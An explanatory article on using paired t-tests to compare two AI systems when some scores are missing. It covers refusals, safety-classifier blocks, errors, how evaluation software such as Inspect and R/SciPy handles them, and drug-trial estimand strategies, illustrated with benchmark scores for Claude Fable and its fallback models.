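# Paired t-tests for comparing two AI systems when some scores are missing

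## How does a paired t-test compare two AI systems?

A paired t-test tests the average difference between two measurements on the same items. Medical researchers use it to compare patients before and after a treatment. AI evaluators use it to compare two systems that have answered the same questions, where a system means a model together with its prompt, tools and safeguards. To find out whether a new version beats the old one, a developer gives both versions the same held-out questions (questions that neither saw in training), grades every answer and compares the average scores. One average will almost always be higher. The test helps the developer judge whether a gap of that size could easily have come from luck, either in which questions were on the list or in which answers the systems happened to produce.

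A paired t-test uses a score for each system's answer to each question, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, though partial credit works too. The paired difference, D, is system A's score on a question minus system B's. With right-or-wrong scoring, D is 1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong. With this scoring, the mean of D over all the questions is A's accuracy minus B's.

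The null hypothesis, which is the claim the evaluator hopes to reject, is that the mean of D is zero over the whole population of questions that the test set represents. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from an unseen, infinite "super-population", so that the scores carry information about a skill and not just about one list. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without some assumption of this kind, the gap on those exact questions is a fixed number and there is nothing to test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from NIST, the US standards agency, calls performance on the fixed list "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly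 in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy, which is what the t-test described here concerns. People who build benchmarks rarely draw questions at random, so the population is partly a fiction, and how far a result applies beyond the list depends on how closely the questions resemble a random draw from that population.

### From differences to a p-value

Suppose the evaluator could draw a fresh set of n questions and run both systems again, many times over. The mean of D would come out a little different each time. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, and a single run is enough to estimate it: take the standard deviation of the observed differences, sd(D), and divide by the square root of n. The t statistic is the observed mean difference measured in standard errors:

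t = mean(D) / (sd(D) / √n)

where sd(D) is the square root of Σ(Dᵢ − mean(D))² / (n − 1).

The p-value is the probability of getting a t at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction, if the null hypothesis were true. Statistical software computes it from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is almost the same as the normal distribution once n reaches the hundreds. By convention, evaluators reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less, which for large n means that t is above about 1.96 or below about −1.96.

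The false-positive rate is how often this procedure rejects a true null hypothesis. A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below any chosen level is no greater than that level. For example, a valid p-value is then 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and 0.01 or less at most 1% of the time. Validity describes long-run rates over many such tests, so a p-value of 0.05 doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the two systems are equally good.

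### An example with every score present

Take 1,000 questions, with right-or-wrong scoring and these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 620 | 120 |
| A wrong | 80 | 180 |

System A's accuracy is 74% and system B's is 70%. The mean of D is (120 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.04. Since D² equals 1 on the 200 questions where the systems disagree and 0 elsewhere, the variance of D is 0.2 − 0.04² = 0.1984, and its standard deviation is about 0.446. Dividing the standard deviation by √1,000 gives a standard error of about 0.0141, so t is about 2.84 and p about 0.005. A 95% confidence interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

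If the evaluator had only the two accuracies, or had given each system a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would combine the separate uncertainties in the two accuracies. It would be √((0.74 × 0.26 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 1,000), or about 0.0201. The same four-point gap would then be only about 2.0 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.046. It would still be significant at the 0.05 level but not at the 0.01 level.

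Pairing helps because hard questions tend to be hard for both systems. The variance of the difference between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the scores rise and fall together. In the example, the variances add to 0.4024 and twice the covariance is 0.204, so the variance of the difference is 0.1984, as found above. An unpaired comparison would need about twice as many questions to reach the same precision.

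Real evaluations show gains of about this size. The correlation between the two systems' scores in the example is 0.51, and Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models on popular evaluations. Across 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The gain is larger when the systems are nearly identical. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares models with compressed versions of themselves. For a model with about 50% accuracy whose compressed version gets a different score on about 10% of questions, they calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times as large as it should be.

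The 800 questions on which the two systems agree have almost no influence on the p-value. With right-or-wrong scores, t is very nearly the difference between the two disagreement counts divided by the square root of their sum. Here that is 40 / √200, or 2.83. McNemar's test, a 1947 method that uses only the disagreements, is based on this ratio. Its exact version treats each disagreement as a fair coin flip and gives the probability that 200 flips split at least as unevenly as 120 to 80, which is about 0.006. The t-test and the exact test agree closely here because 200 disagreements are enough for the two methods to give similar results.

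### Two kinds of noise

The standard error covers luck of two sorts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from having one sample of questions and not another, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question on different tries. The two add up:

variance of D = variance across questions of the expected D + average variance of D within a question

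Pairing can reduce only the noise that comes from the questions (data noise). The randomness in A's answer to question 17 is independent of the randomness in B's, so this prediction noise doesn't cancel. Wang measured both kinds of noise over a very large number of model pairs and found that prediction noise is usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. The balance depends on settings such as the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On a code-reasoning test, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8, and data noise dominated at 0.2.

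Asking each question several times and averaging the scores can greatly reduce the gap needed for a significant result. For two models near 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the gap needed for a p-value below 0.05 at about 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging. The averaging has to come before the test, because entering repeated answers to the same question as separate rows makes the standard error too small. Miller recommends averaging within each question first so that n remains the number of questions.

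### What the test assumes

The test requires that the questions are independent draws and that there are enough of them for the mean of D to be approximately normally distributed. D itself doesn't have to be normally distributed, and it can't be, because its only possible values are −1, 0 and 1.

Independence fails when questions come in groups. A reading-comprehension test may have a dozen questions on one passage, and a system that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. Those questions carry less information than a dozen unrelated ones, but the formula treats them as independent. The usual fix is the clustered standard error. To compute it, one sums the deviations of D from its overall mean within each group, squares each group's sum, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by n. Deviations with the same sign within a group add up and make the standard error larger,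 while unrelated deviations mostly cancel and leave it about the same.

The correction can be large. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three evaluations. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 1.88 times on MGSM, which puts the same grade-school mathematics problems in many languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. These figures are for one model's average score. In a paired comparison, some of the group effect cancels because a difficult passage lowers both systems' scores, but any advantage one system has on particular passages remains. Kotawala checked whether the MMLU-Pro benchmark was big enough to detect gaps of the size displayed between the nine pairs of neighbours in the leaderboard's top ten, using a 0.05 level and an 80% chance of detection. It was too small for four pairs if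 the questions were treated as independent, and for six if they were grouped by subject. In the worked example, a clustered standard error only 1.5 times the ordinary one would lower t to 1.89 and raise p to about 0.06.

Clustered standard errors also need a fair number of clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems and scored one small model on each set. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals on the 10-template sets contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, another way of allowing for clusters, raised that to only 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Qiu got close to 95% by estimating the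 variation between templates from separate data.

There is less agreement on how many questions the normal approximation needs. Wang applies it above 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, want at least a few hundred (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation). They simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often the intervals contained the truth. For a single system and 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, a false-positive rate of 7.5% instead of 5%. Results were much worse with 3, 10 or 30 questions, and paired comparisons had the same problem at small sizes. They recommend Bayesian intervals for small tests but decline to name a cut-off. The disagreement with Wang is smaller than it looks, because the simulations by Bowyer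 and colleagues gave equal weight to every accuracy from 0 to 100%, including the extremes, where the approximation is least accurate.

For right-or-wrong scores, the number of disagreements is a better guide to whether the t-test's p-value is reliable than the number of questions. Suppose a test has 30 questions, A alone is right on five of them, B alone on none, and the two agree on the other 25. The t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. An exact calculation that treats each disagreement as a fair coin flip gives 0.06, because five flips all land the same way one time in sixteen. An evaluator has much the same problem when two systems agree on 990 questions out of 1,000, because they disagree on only 10.

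The 5% false-positive rate also applies only to a single comparison planned in advance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair showed a statistically significant difference in 19% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to about 4%.

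A large p-value may only mean that the test had too few questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 0.05 level, a test needs roughly 7.85 times the variance of D, divided by δ², questions. With the variance in the worked example, detecting a four-point gap takes about 970 questions. If the systems still disagreed on a fifth of the questions, detecting a three-point gap would take about 1,740.

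### When a score is missing

The calculations so far need two scores for every question. If system B refuses question 17, its run crashes, or the grader can't interpret its output, question 17 has no D. A question is a complete pair if both systems have a score on it, and a half-observed pair if only one does. Each question has an indicator, R, which is 1 for a complete pair and 0 otherwise. The easy approach, called the complete-pairs test, is to drop every question with R = 0 and apply the same formula to the rest, with n now the number of complete pairs. Its result can be misleading when R is related to D.

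Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on. Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on any score or any feature of the question. For example, if an evaluator sends out the questions in shuffled order and a server failure loses two minutes of answers, the lost answers belong to whichever questions happened to be in the queue.

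Scores are missing at random (MAR) if whether a score is missing depends only on things the evaluator observed. For example, scores are MAR if a system crashes more often on long prompts, the log records the length of every prompt, and crashes among prompts of the same length are unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. These scores are not missing at random in the everyday sense, because long prompts lose more of them.

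Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) if whether a score is missing depends on unobserved values, such as the missing score itself. For example, a coding agent might run out of time mostly on tasks it was about to fail. Then, even among tasks with identical recorded data, the missing scores would have been zero more often than the observed ones.

The category of missing data depends on what was recorded as well as on why the scores are missing. In the long-prompt example, if the log did not include prompt lengths and long prompts were also harder, the same crashes would make the scores MNAR.

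Data can provide evidence against scores being missing completely at random (MCAR), but they can't establish that they are. In *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on how earlier messages in a conversation affect language models' judgments, about 7% of 84,088 responses contained no readable yes or no. That share differed between experimental conditions by far more than chance would allow, and it ranged from 0.05% for one model to 28.4% for another, so the missing answers were not MCAR. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), which had language models fill in a questionnaire, found no pattern in which items LLaMa left blank and took this as support for MCAR. The lack of a pattern is some support, but a model that skipped an item whenever its answer would have been extreme could leave blanks just as scattered, and those would not be MCAR.

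## Why do scores go missing, and what does evaluation software do with them?

A question gets a score only if the model gives an answer, any safety classifier lets the answer through, the machines keep running, and the grader returns a verdict that the software can read. When one of these steps fails, the evaluation software records either a missing score or a zero. The paired t-test counts that zero as a real score, so many failures never show up as missing data.

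### Whose output failed?

A score can go missing because the model explicitly refuses, returns an empty answer or ignores the requested format. Explicit refusals can be a small share of these failures. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between two defensible options in scenarios about cultural values. In English, 2,658 of 148,500 responses (1.8%) contained no usable choice, and only 51 of those were explicit refusals. Most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

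It is sometimes unclear whether a model or the software around it caused a failure. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, then ran a second test with up to ten rewordings of most questions. One small model, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning, failed on 35.5% of the reworded prompts. For these failures, its records held the numeric codes that stand for pieces of text but no readable answer. The fault could lie in the model or in the software that turns the codes into words.

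A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and can block them. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, a block reaches the user as a normal, successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and often no text. Software that looks only for errors will treat it as an empty answer. Harmless questions can trigger a classifier. In the second LALA run, a content filter blocked 47 of Claude Fable 5's 2,131 answers. Evaluators can also cause blocks by how they write prompts. One of Anthropic's categories covers requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, and a common trigger is a prompt that tells the model to fill in a reasoning section before it answers. Evaluators often use this format.

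Not every set-up includes a classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without classifiers. In a paired comparison with this set-up, a classifier can cause missing scores only for the proprietary system, and each missing score leaves a half-observed pair.

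Infrastructure failures include API errors, dropped network connections, task timeouts, and crashed containers (the isolated environments in which agents run their code). These failures can look like refusals. For example, Anthropic lets developers name a fallback model to answer when the first model's safeguards block a request. If the fallback is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so the log records the overload as a refusal.

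The grader is often another language model, which may refuse to grade an answer or reply with text from which the software can't extract a grade. An unusable reference answer also prevents grading, but it normally removes the question for both systems, so it doesn't leave a pair with only one score.

Logs don't always show which of these things happened. In the first LALA run, Fable returned six blank answers after three attempts at each question, and Foster and colleagues could not confirm whether a safety filter was responsible.

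### What Inspect records

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three things that can happen when a scorer, the code that grades an answer, finishes with a question:

- It returns a verdict, and Inspect includes the verdict in the average.
- It raises an error, and Inspect stores the error but no score.
- It returns an unscored result, which Inspect stores as NaN ("not a number") and leaves out of the average.

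Inspect's documentation gives an example with four questions. The system gets one right and one wrong, the scorer crashes on another, and the grader's verdict on the last is unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the two questions that were scored. If the crash had come earlier, while the system was still working on its answer, Inspect could grade whatever the system had produced by then, using the score_on_error option. If the scorer marked that unfinished work wrong, accuracy would be 1/3. Zero-scoring, which counts every refusal, crash and unscorable output as a wrong answer, would give 1/4.

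When a piece of text is unreadable, the outcome depends on who wrote it. Inspect's usual treatment of each failure is as follows:

| What failed | What Inspect does by default | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the wrong format | Marks the answer incorrect | Counts as 0 |
| The model returned nothing or refused in words | Marks it "no answer", if the scorer detects it | Counts as 0 |
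| A classifier blocked the request | Grades whatever output there is | Usually counts as 0 |
| The API, container or scoring code failed | Records an error and stops the run | No score |
| The grader's verdict was unreadable | Stores NaN | Left out |

Inspect's default averaging step turns the "no answer" label into a zero before computing accuracy, so the summary no longer separates refusals from wrong answers. An evaluator who wants to tell them apart has to check the records of individual runs.

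Errors leave scores missing only if the evaluator lets the run continue despite them. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* explains that Inspect stops at the first error by default, which is impractical for a long run on an unreliable API. The evaluator can instead set a limit, such as 10% of the questions. Inspect then finishes the run as long as errors stay within that limit, so up to 10% of the questions may have no score.

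### One setting for blocked requests

Inspect's treatment of a classifier refusal depends on a setting called fail_on_refusal. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that with the setting off, which is the default, Inspect treats a refusal like any other output. The question typically scores zero, just as it would if the system had attempted the task and failed. With the setting on, Inspect treats the refusal as an error and the question gets no score.

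Other settings can undo this. If score_on_error is also on, Inspect grades the output produced before the refusal, and the score is usually zero again. If the evaluator has named a fallback model, the question may get an ordinary score, but for that model's answer. Inspect logs which model answered.

The choice of setting can decide the result of a t-test. In the worked example with 1,000 questions, system A scored 74%, system B scored 70%, and p was about 0.005. Suppose that 50 of B's 300 wrong answers were really classifier refusals, and that A was right on 40 of those 50 questions. By default, the refusals still count as wrong answers, so the result stays the same. If the evaluator turns fail_on_refusal on and lets the run continue past errors, the 50 questions become half-observed pairs and the complete-pairs test drops them. The number of questions that only A got right falls from 120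 to 80, which equals the number that only B got right, so the mean difference is zero and p is 1. Both calculations are correct, but only the first counts refusals against B.

### Averages and retries

When an evaluator asks each question several times, a missing score may not show up in the summary. Suppose a system answers a question twice. The first answer is correct, but the grader's verdict on the second is unreadable. Inspect's default method averages only the scores that exist, so the question gets 1.0 and the summary counts it as scored. If the second answer had been wrong, the average would have been 0.5.

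The question then enters the t-test with R = 1, like any other complete pair. If runs go unscored for reasons unrelated to answer quality, the average is noisier but not biased. If the unscored runs would mostly have been wrong, the average is too high.

GYROval has many gaps of this kind. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 50 times per model and averaged the usable responses. In 38 cases, a model gave no usable response in any of its 30 runs on a scenario, which accounts for 1,140 of the 2,658 missing English responses. The other 1,518, more than half, were left out of averages that look complete.

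Inspect can rerun questions that ended in an error, which makes sense when the network caused the error. But UK AISI warns that retries can shift the distribution of results. If an agent has a bug that only certain inputs trigger, those inputs get extra attempts and therefore more chances to succeed.

Suppose that on some question an agent is right 30% of the time, wrong 30% of the time, and crashes 40% of the time. If crashes count as wrong, its expected score is 0.30. Allowing one retry after a crash raises the score to 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.42, and retrying until the agent finishes raises it to 0.50. The 0.50 is fairer if an unreliable network causes the crashes, because the agent never had a proper attempt, but retries hide a real weakness if the agent's own code causes them. In a paired comparison, retries help whichever system crashes more.

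UK AISI recommends checking afterwards whether retried questions have significantly different results from the rest. This check is worth doing, but it can't show how much the retries changed the score, because a difference could also arise if the questions that cause crashes are harder or easier than average.

Some grading failures can also give a system a second attempt at a question. If the grader's API fails and the error reaches the scorer, a retry can rerun the whole question, including the system's answer. An unreadable verdict from the grader doesn't trigger a rerun.

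Scores can also go missing when tasks hang. If the whole evaluation process dies, Inspect by default reruns the questions that were in progress. Some agent tasks hang every time, so the reruns can go on forever. The evaluator can end the loop by recording those tasks as errors, which leaves them without scores.

### Rules in published benchmarks

Benchmark authors also set their own rules, which differ. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for 11 health professions. They counted every refusal, unreadable answer, API failure and lost result as wrong, so that every model would have the same number of questions in its denominator and none could raise its accuracy by declining hard ones. The second reason is a good one for refusals but doesn't apply to server errors, which the model doesn't control.

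Xun and colleagues applied the same rule in a paired comparison, in which the same model answered image questions with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. Xun and colleagues scored these answers as wrong, so some of the measured benefit of images comes from questions on which the model declined to guess. They examined this effect separately by making the models guess.

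GYROval leaves out refusals and unreadable responses. Its scenarios have no right answer, and a model's score is the share of its responses that favour one side of a value scale. Scoring a missing response as zero would therefore count it as a choice of the other side. As a check, Didenko and colleagues replaced each missing response with the most common response to that scenario and repeated the analysis.

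LALA gives zero to blank answers and failed outputs, including the 47 that a safety filter blocked. Foster and colleagues also report what happens without the failures, and for one pair of models the order reverses. These are the scores that GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the grader, gave to Ministral Reasoning and its sibling Ministral Instruct in the run with reworded questions:

| | Ministral Reasoning | Ministral Instruct |
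|---|---|---|
| Failures count as zero, 222 questions | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Failures left out, 199 questions | 29.8% | 28.3% |

The second row covers only questions on which Reasoning gave at least one readable answer. Restricting the comparison to these questions turns Reasoning's 8.6-point deficit into a small lead of 1.5 points. Instruct's score is almost the same on both sets of questions, so nearly all of the change comes from removing Reasoning's zeros.

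The rule mattered much less where failures were rare. In the first run, which human experts graded, only 41 of 4,012 answers were blank. Foster and colleagues recalculated the scores on the 187 shared questions for which all 17 models returned text. No score changed by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight models kept their ranks.

Even so, dropping questions changed the scores of models that had answered them. Fable's score rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 64.4% to 63.4%. Foster and colleagues point out that this kind of restriction discards a good answer whenever another model left the question blank. The complete-pairs test likewise discards one system's answer when the other system's is missing.

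### What the t-test function does with a gap

If scores are still missing when the t-test is run, the result depends on the statistics package. R drops incomplete pairs without a warning. Pikal (2025), in *Did behavior of "paired" argument in t.test() change?*, a post on the R-help mailing list, quotes the help page for R's t-test function: missing values are "silently removed (in pairs if paired is TRUE)". The printed result includes the degrees of freedom, which are one less than the number of complete pairs. If a 1,000-question test has 949 degrees of freedom, R dropped 50 questions.

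SciPy, a scientific library for Python, is more cautious. Its paired t-test has a setting called nan_policy with three options:

- "propagate", the default, returns NaN as the result if any score is NaN.
- "raise" stops with an error.
- "omit" leaves the missing values out.

For paired data, SciPy's *A Design Specification for nan_policy* says that "omit" should remove both scores in a pair if either is missing, as R does. If the 50 blocked questions in the earlier example reached the test as NaN, R and SciPy with "omit" would both return a p-value of 1, while SciPy's default would return NaN. If Inspect had already stored the refusals as zeros, R and SciPy would both return a p-value of about 0.005.

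SciPy's default protects an evaluator only if the NaN is still in the data when the test runs. Inspect stores NaN for an unreadable verdict, but a question that ended in an error may have no score entry. If the evaluator then merges the two systems' results by keeping only the questions that appear in both files, the merge removes the half-observed pairs before SciPy receives any data, and the test returns an ordinary p-value.

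Removing each system's missing scores separately is worse, because it can pair scores from different questions. An older R-help thread, *Bug in t.test?*, describes data with one value missing from each group, in different pairs. R's formula interface removed both missing values before it formed the pairs. It then matched the nine remaining values on each side in order, and the results were meaningless. The current help page, as Pikal quotes it, has an example that names the two columns as a pair, which keeps each value with its partner.

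The same mistake is possible in SciPy. Its function requires two lists of the same length, so it rejects the data if one system is missing more scores than the other. If each is missing 20 scores on different questions, the lists have equal lengths and the t-test runs on mismatched pairs. Evaluators can avoid this by matching scores on a question identifier before removing any, and by comparing the number of complete pairs with the number of questions in the evaluation.

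## Which difference should be tested when a system refuses some questions?

In the worked example, counting system B's 50 refusals as wrong answers gives a p-value of about 0.005, and dropping those questions gives a p-value of 1. Both p-values can be valid because they test different null hypotheses. The first hypothesis is that the two systems are equally accurate over all the questions when refusals count as wrong, and the second is that they are equally accurate on the questions both of them answer. The data are strong evidence against the first hypothesis and no evidence against the second.

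A p-value is valid only for the null hypothesis it tests, so an evaluator first has to state exactly which difference the comparison is meant to estimate, including how refusals count. Statisticians call this quantity an estimand.

For some target differences, a refusal is an outcome, not a missing value. A customer who asks for help and is refused has received a result, even if it is worthless. A lost network connection does leave a missing value, because the system might have answered well but the evaluator never saw the answer.

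### Four target differences

If an evaluator counts refusals as wrong, each system's score is the share of all questions it answers correctly. A developer who calls a model through an API with no fallback needs this number, because a refused request leaves the developer's customers without an answer. Refusals leave no missing scores because each one counts as zero.

A second target is the accuracy of the product as deployed, including its fallback. When a question is blocked, the fallback's answer is scored instead. A customer choosing between two finished products needs this measure. No scores are missing as long as the evaluator runs the fallback and it answers. Because the result describes the whole product, it can change when the developer changes the classifier or the fallback, even if the main model stays the same.

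An evaluator can also compare accuracy on the questions that both systems answer. This suits a user whose work never involves the blocked topics, or who can easily send refused questions elsewhere. Refusals cause no missing scores here either, because the refused questions lie outside the target. But the set of questions depends on which two systems are compared. With three systems, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each on a different set. The evaluator also needs a rule for questions that a system refuses on one try and answers on another.

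The last target is the accuracy the systems would have had if neither had refused anything. A safety researcher needs this figure to judge what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards, and an organisation needs it if it has approved access to a version with fewer safeguards. Under this target, every refusal does leave a missing score, because the system never produced the answer the evaluator wants to grade. The evaluator has to run a version without the safeguards or make assumptions about the missing scores.

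The worked example shows how far apart the four can be. System A answered 40 of the 50 refused questions correctly. Suppose that B's fallback gets 30 of them right, and that B with its safeguards off would have got 45 right. (A was also right on 27 of those 30, and on 37 of those 45.)

| Target difference | B's correct answers on the 50 refused questions | A minus B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as wrong | 0 | 4.0 points | 0.005 |
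| Product with fallback | 30 | 1.0 point | 0.45 |
| Questions both systems answer | Left out | 0 points | 1 |
| Neither system refuses anything | 45 | −0.5 points | 0.70 |

An evaluator has to choose which difference to test before seeing the results. Testing several differences and reporting the smallest p-value is not a valid test because it produces too many false positives, as does testing six pairs of systems at the 0.05 level.

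### How drug trials handle the same problem

Patients in a drug trial may stop taking the drug, switch to another or die before the final measurement. In November 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug trials, adopted a guideline on such events, the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, known as E9(R1). The US Food and Drug Administration issued it as guidance in 2021, titled *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*.

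In the guideline, an "intercurrent event" is something that happens after treatment starts and affects what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as stopping the drug because of side effects. Missing data are data that would be meaningful for the chosen estimand but that nobody collected. When a patient leaves the study, the later measurements may be missing in this sense. The same uncollected measurement can count as missing for one estimand and be irrelevant to another.

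In an AI evaluation, a refusal resembles an intercurrent event, and a server failure on the evaluator's side is closer to a patient leaving the study. The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each has a counterpart for refusals:

| Strategy | Example in a drug trial | Counterpart for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Composite variable | Count a patient who stops because of side effects as a treatment failure | Count the refusal as wrong |
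| Treatment policy | Use the final measurement whether or not the patient took extra medication | Grade the final answer, whichever model wrote it |
| Principal stratum | Study only the patients who could tolerate the drug | Use only the questions that both systems answer |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if extra medication had not been available | Estimate accuracy if neither system had refused |
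| While on treatment | Measure symptoms up to the patient's death | Grade an agent's work up to the moment of the block |

The principal stratum strategy is much easier to carry out in a paired AI evaluation than in an ordinary drug trial. It sorts patients into four strata, according to whether they would have the event on both treatments, on neither, only on the first, or only on the second. In a trial where each patient gets one treatment, researchers can't observe what would have happened on the other, so they have to infer each patient's stratum. The FDA text warns against comparing the patients who had no event on one treatment with those who had none on the other, since they may be different kinds of patients. The equivalent mistake is to compare A's accuracy on the questions A answered with B's accuracy on the questions B answered. An evaluator who has given both systems every question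 can avoid this by using only the questions that both answered. Because models answer somewhat randomly, though, the questions a system refuses in a single run may differ somewhat from the ones it tends to refuse.

For hypothetical strategies, the guideline says researchers should specify the scenario. "If the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the medication might be unavailable or the patient might not need it. "If the system had not refused" is also ambiguous, because it could mean switching off a safety classifier or training the model to be more willing, and these might produce different scores. The guideline also questions whether regulators should care how a drug would perform if patients who had bad reactions had kept taking it. Similarly, a customer might have little use for knowing how well a product would perform without safeguards that the developer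 will never remove, though a safety researcher would have more reason to want to know.

The guideline allows different strategies for different events in the same trial, and it tells researchers to decide on the clinical question before choosing what data to collect. For AI evaluations, this means researchers should choose how refusals count rather than leave it to a default in the evaluation software.

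### Claude Fable with and without its fallback

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos show how much the choice can matter. The *System Card* for version 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same trained weights. Fable is generally available and has classifiers for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted and is available only to approved organisations.

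When Fable's classifiers blocked a request, the outcome depended on how the customer reached the model. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically sent the request to Claude Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model when Fable 5 came out. The API refused the request by default, but developers could opt in to a fallback. "The product as deployed" was therefore different for app users than for developers who kept the API's default.

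*Claude Fable 5.1* (Vals AI, 2026) gives scores under two rules for Fable 5.1, which was released in September 2026. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The score fell from 22.90% to 10.69% on SRE Bench, which is named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. The fallbacks had assisted on 195 of the 262 tasks.

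These figures are enough to work out a third score, on the tasks that Fable completed without help. Of 262 tasks, 10.69% is 28, and all 28 passes came from the 67 unassisted tasks, so Fable's accuracy on those was 41.8%. The same arithmetic works for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work done through a computer's command line:

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| With fallback | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | 227 of 267 (85.0%) |
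| Assisted tasks count as failures | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | 211 of 267 (79.0%) |
| Unassisted tasks only | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | 211 of 244 (86.5%) |
| Assisted tasks only | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | 16 of 23 (69.6%) |

The scores are linked by two identities:

score with refusals as wrong = share answered × accuracy when answering

score with fallback = that score + share refused × fallback's accuracy on the refused tasks

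For SRE Bench, 25.6% × 41.8% is 10.7%, and adding 74.4% × 16.4% gives 22.9%. A low score with refusals counted as wrong can therefore come from many refusals, poor answers or both, but on SRE Bench most of the shortfall comes from refusals.

Fable's 41.8% pass rate on SRE Bench covers only the 67 unassisted tasks, which are the ones its classifiers let through. These tasks may be easier or harder than the rest, so the rate may not reflect Fable's ability on the whole benchmark. The pass rate on assisted tasks is low, but that could be because those tasks are harder, the fallbacks are weaker, or both. Comparing Fable's 41.8% with another model's score requires the other model's results on the same 67 tasks, not on all 262. With so few tasks, the standard error of Fable's score alone is about 6 points.

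For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the 267 "tasks" appear to be three attempts at each of 89 unique tasks, the number Anthropic gives for the benchmark. An evaluator who averages the attempts before running a paired t-test has to decide whether to count a task as answered by Fable if one of the three attempts needed a fallback.

Suppose an evaluator compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, which is also Fable's fallback. On every question that goes straight to the fallback, the test compares Opus 5 with itself, so the expected difference is zero. The more often Fable refuses, the more alike the two products look. This result is correct for a customer choosing between the products, but it understates any difference between the models. The FDA text describes the same effect in trials meant to show that two drugs are about equally good, where patients who switch to another medication can make the two groups look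 similar for reasons unrelated to the original drugs.

### Four scores for one science test

The scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written to be hard for non-experts, are even further apart. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives 93.18% with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI's score was 55.56% when refusals were counted as failures, which moved Fable from second place to 94th.

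Neither source gives the number of refused questions, but the two scores set a minimum for Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. Opus must have supplied correct answers to 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62% of the questions, so Fable answered at most 62.38%. Fable was right on 55.56% of the full set, so its accuracy when it answered was at least 55.56 / 62.38, or 89%.

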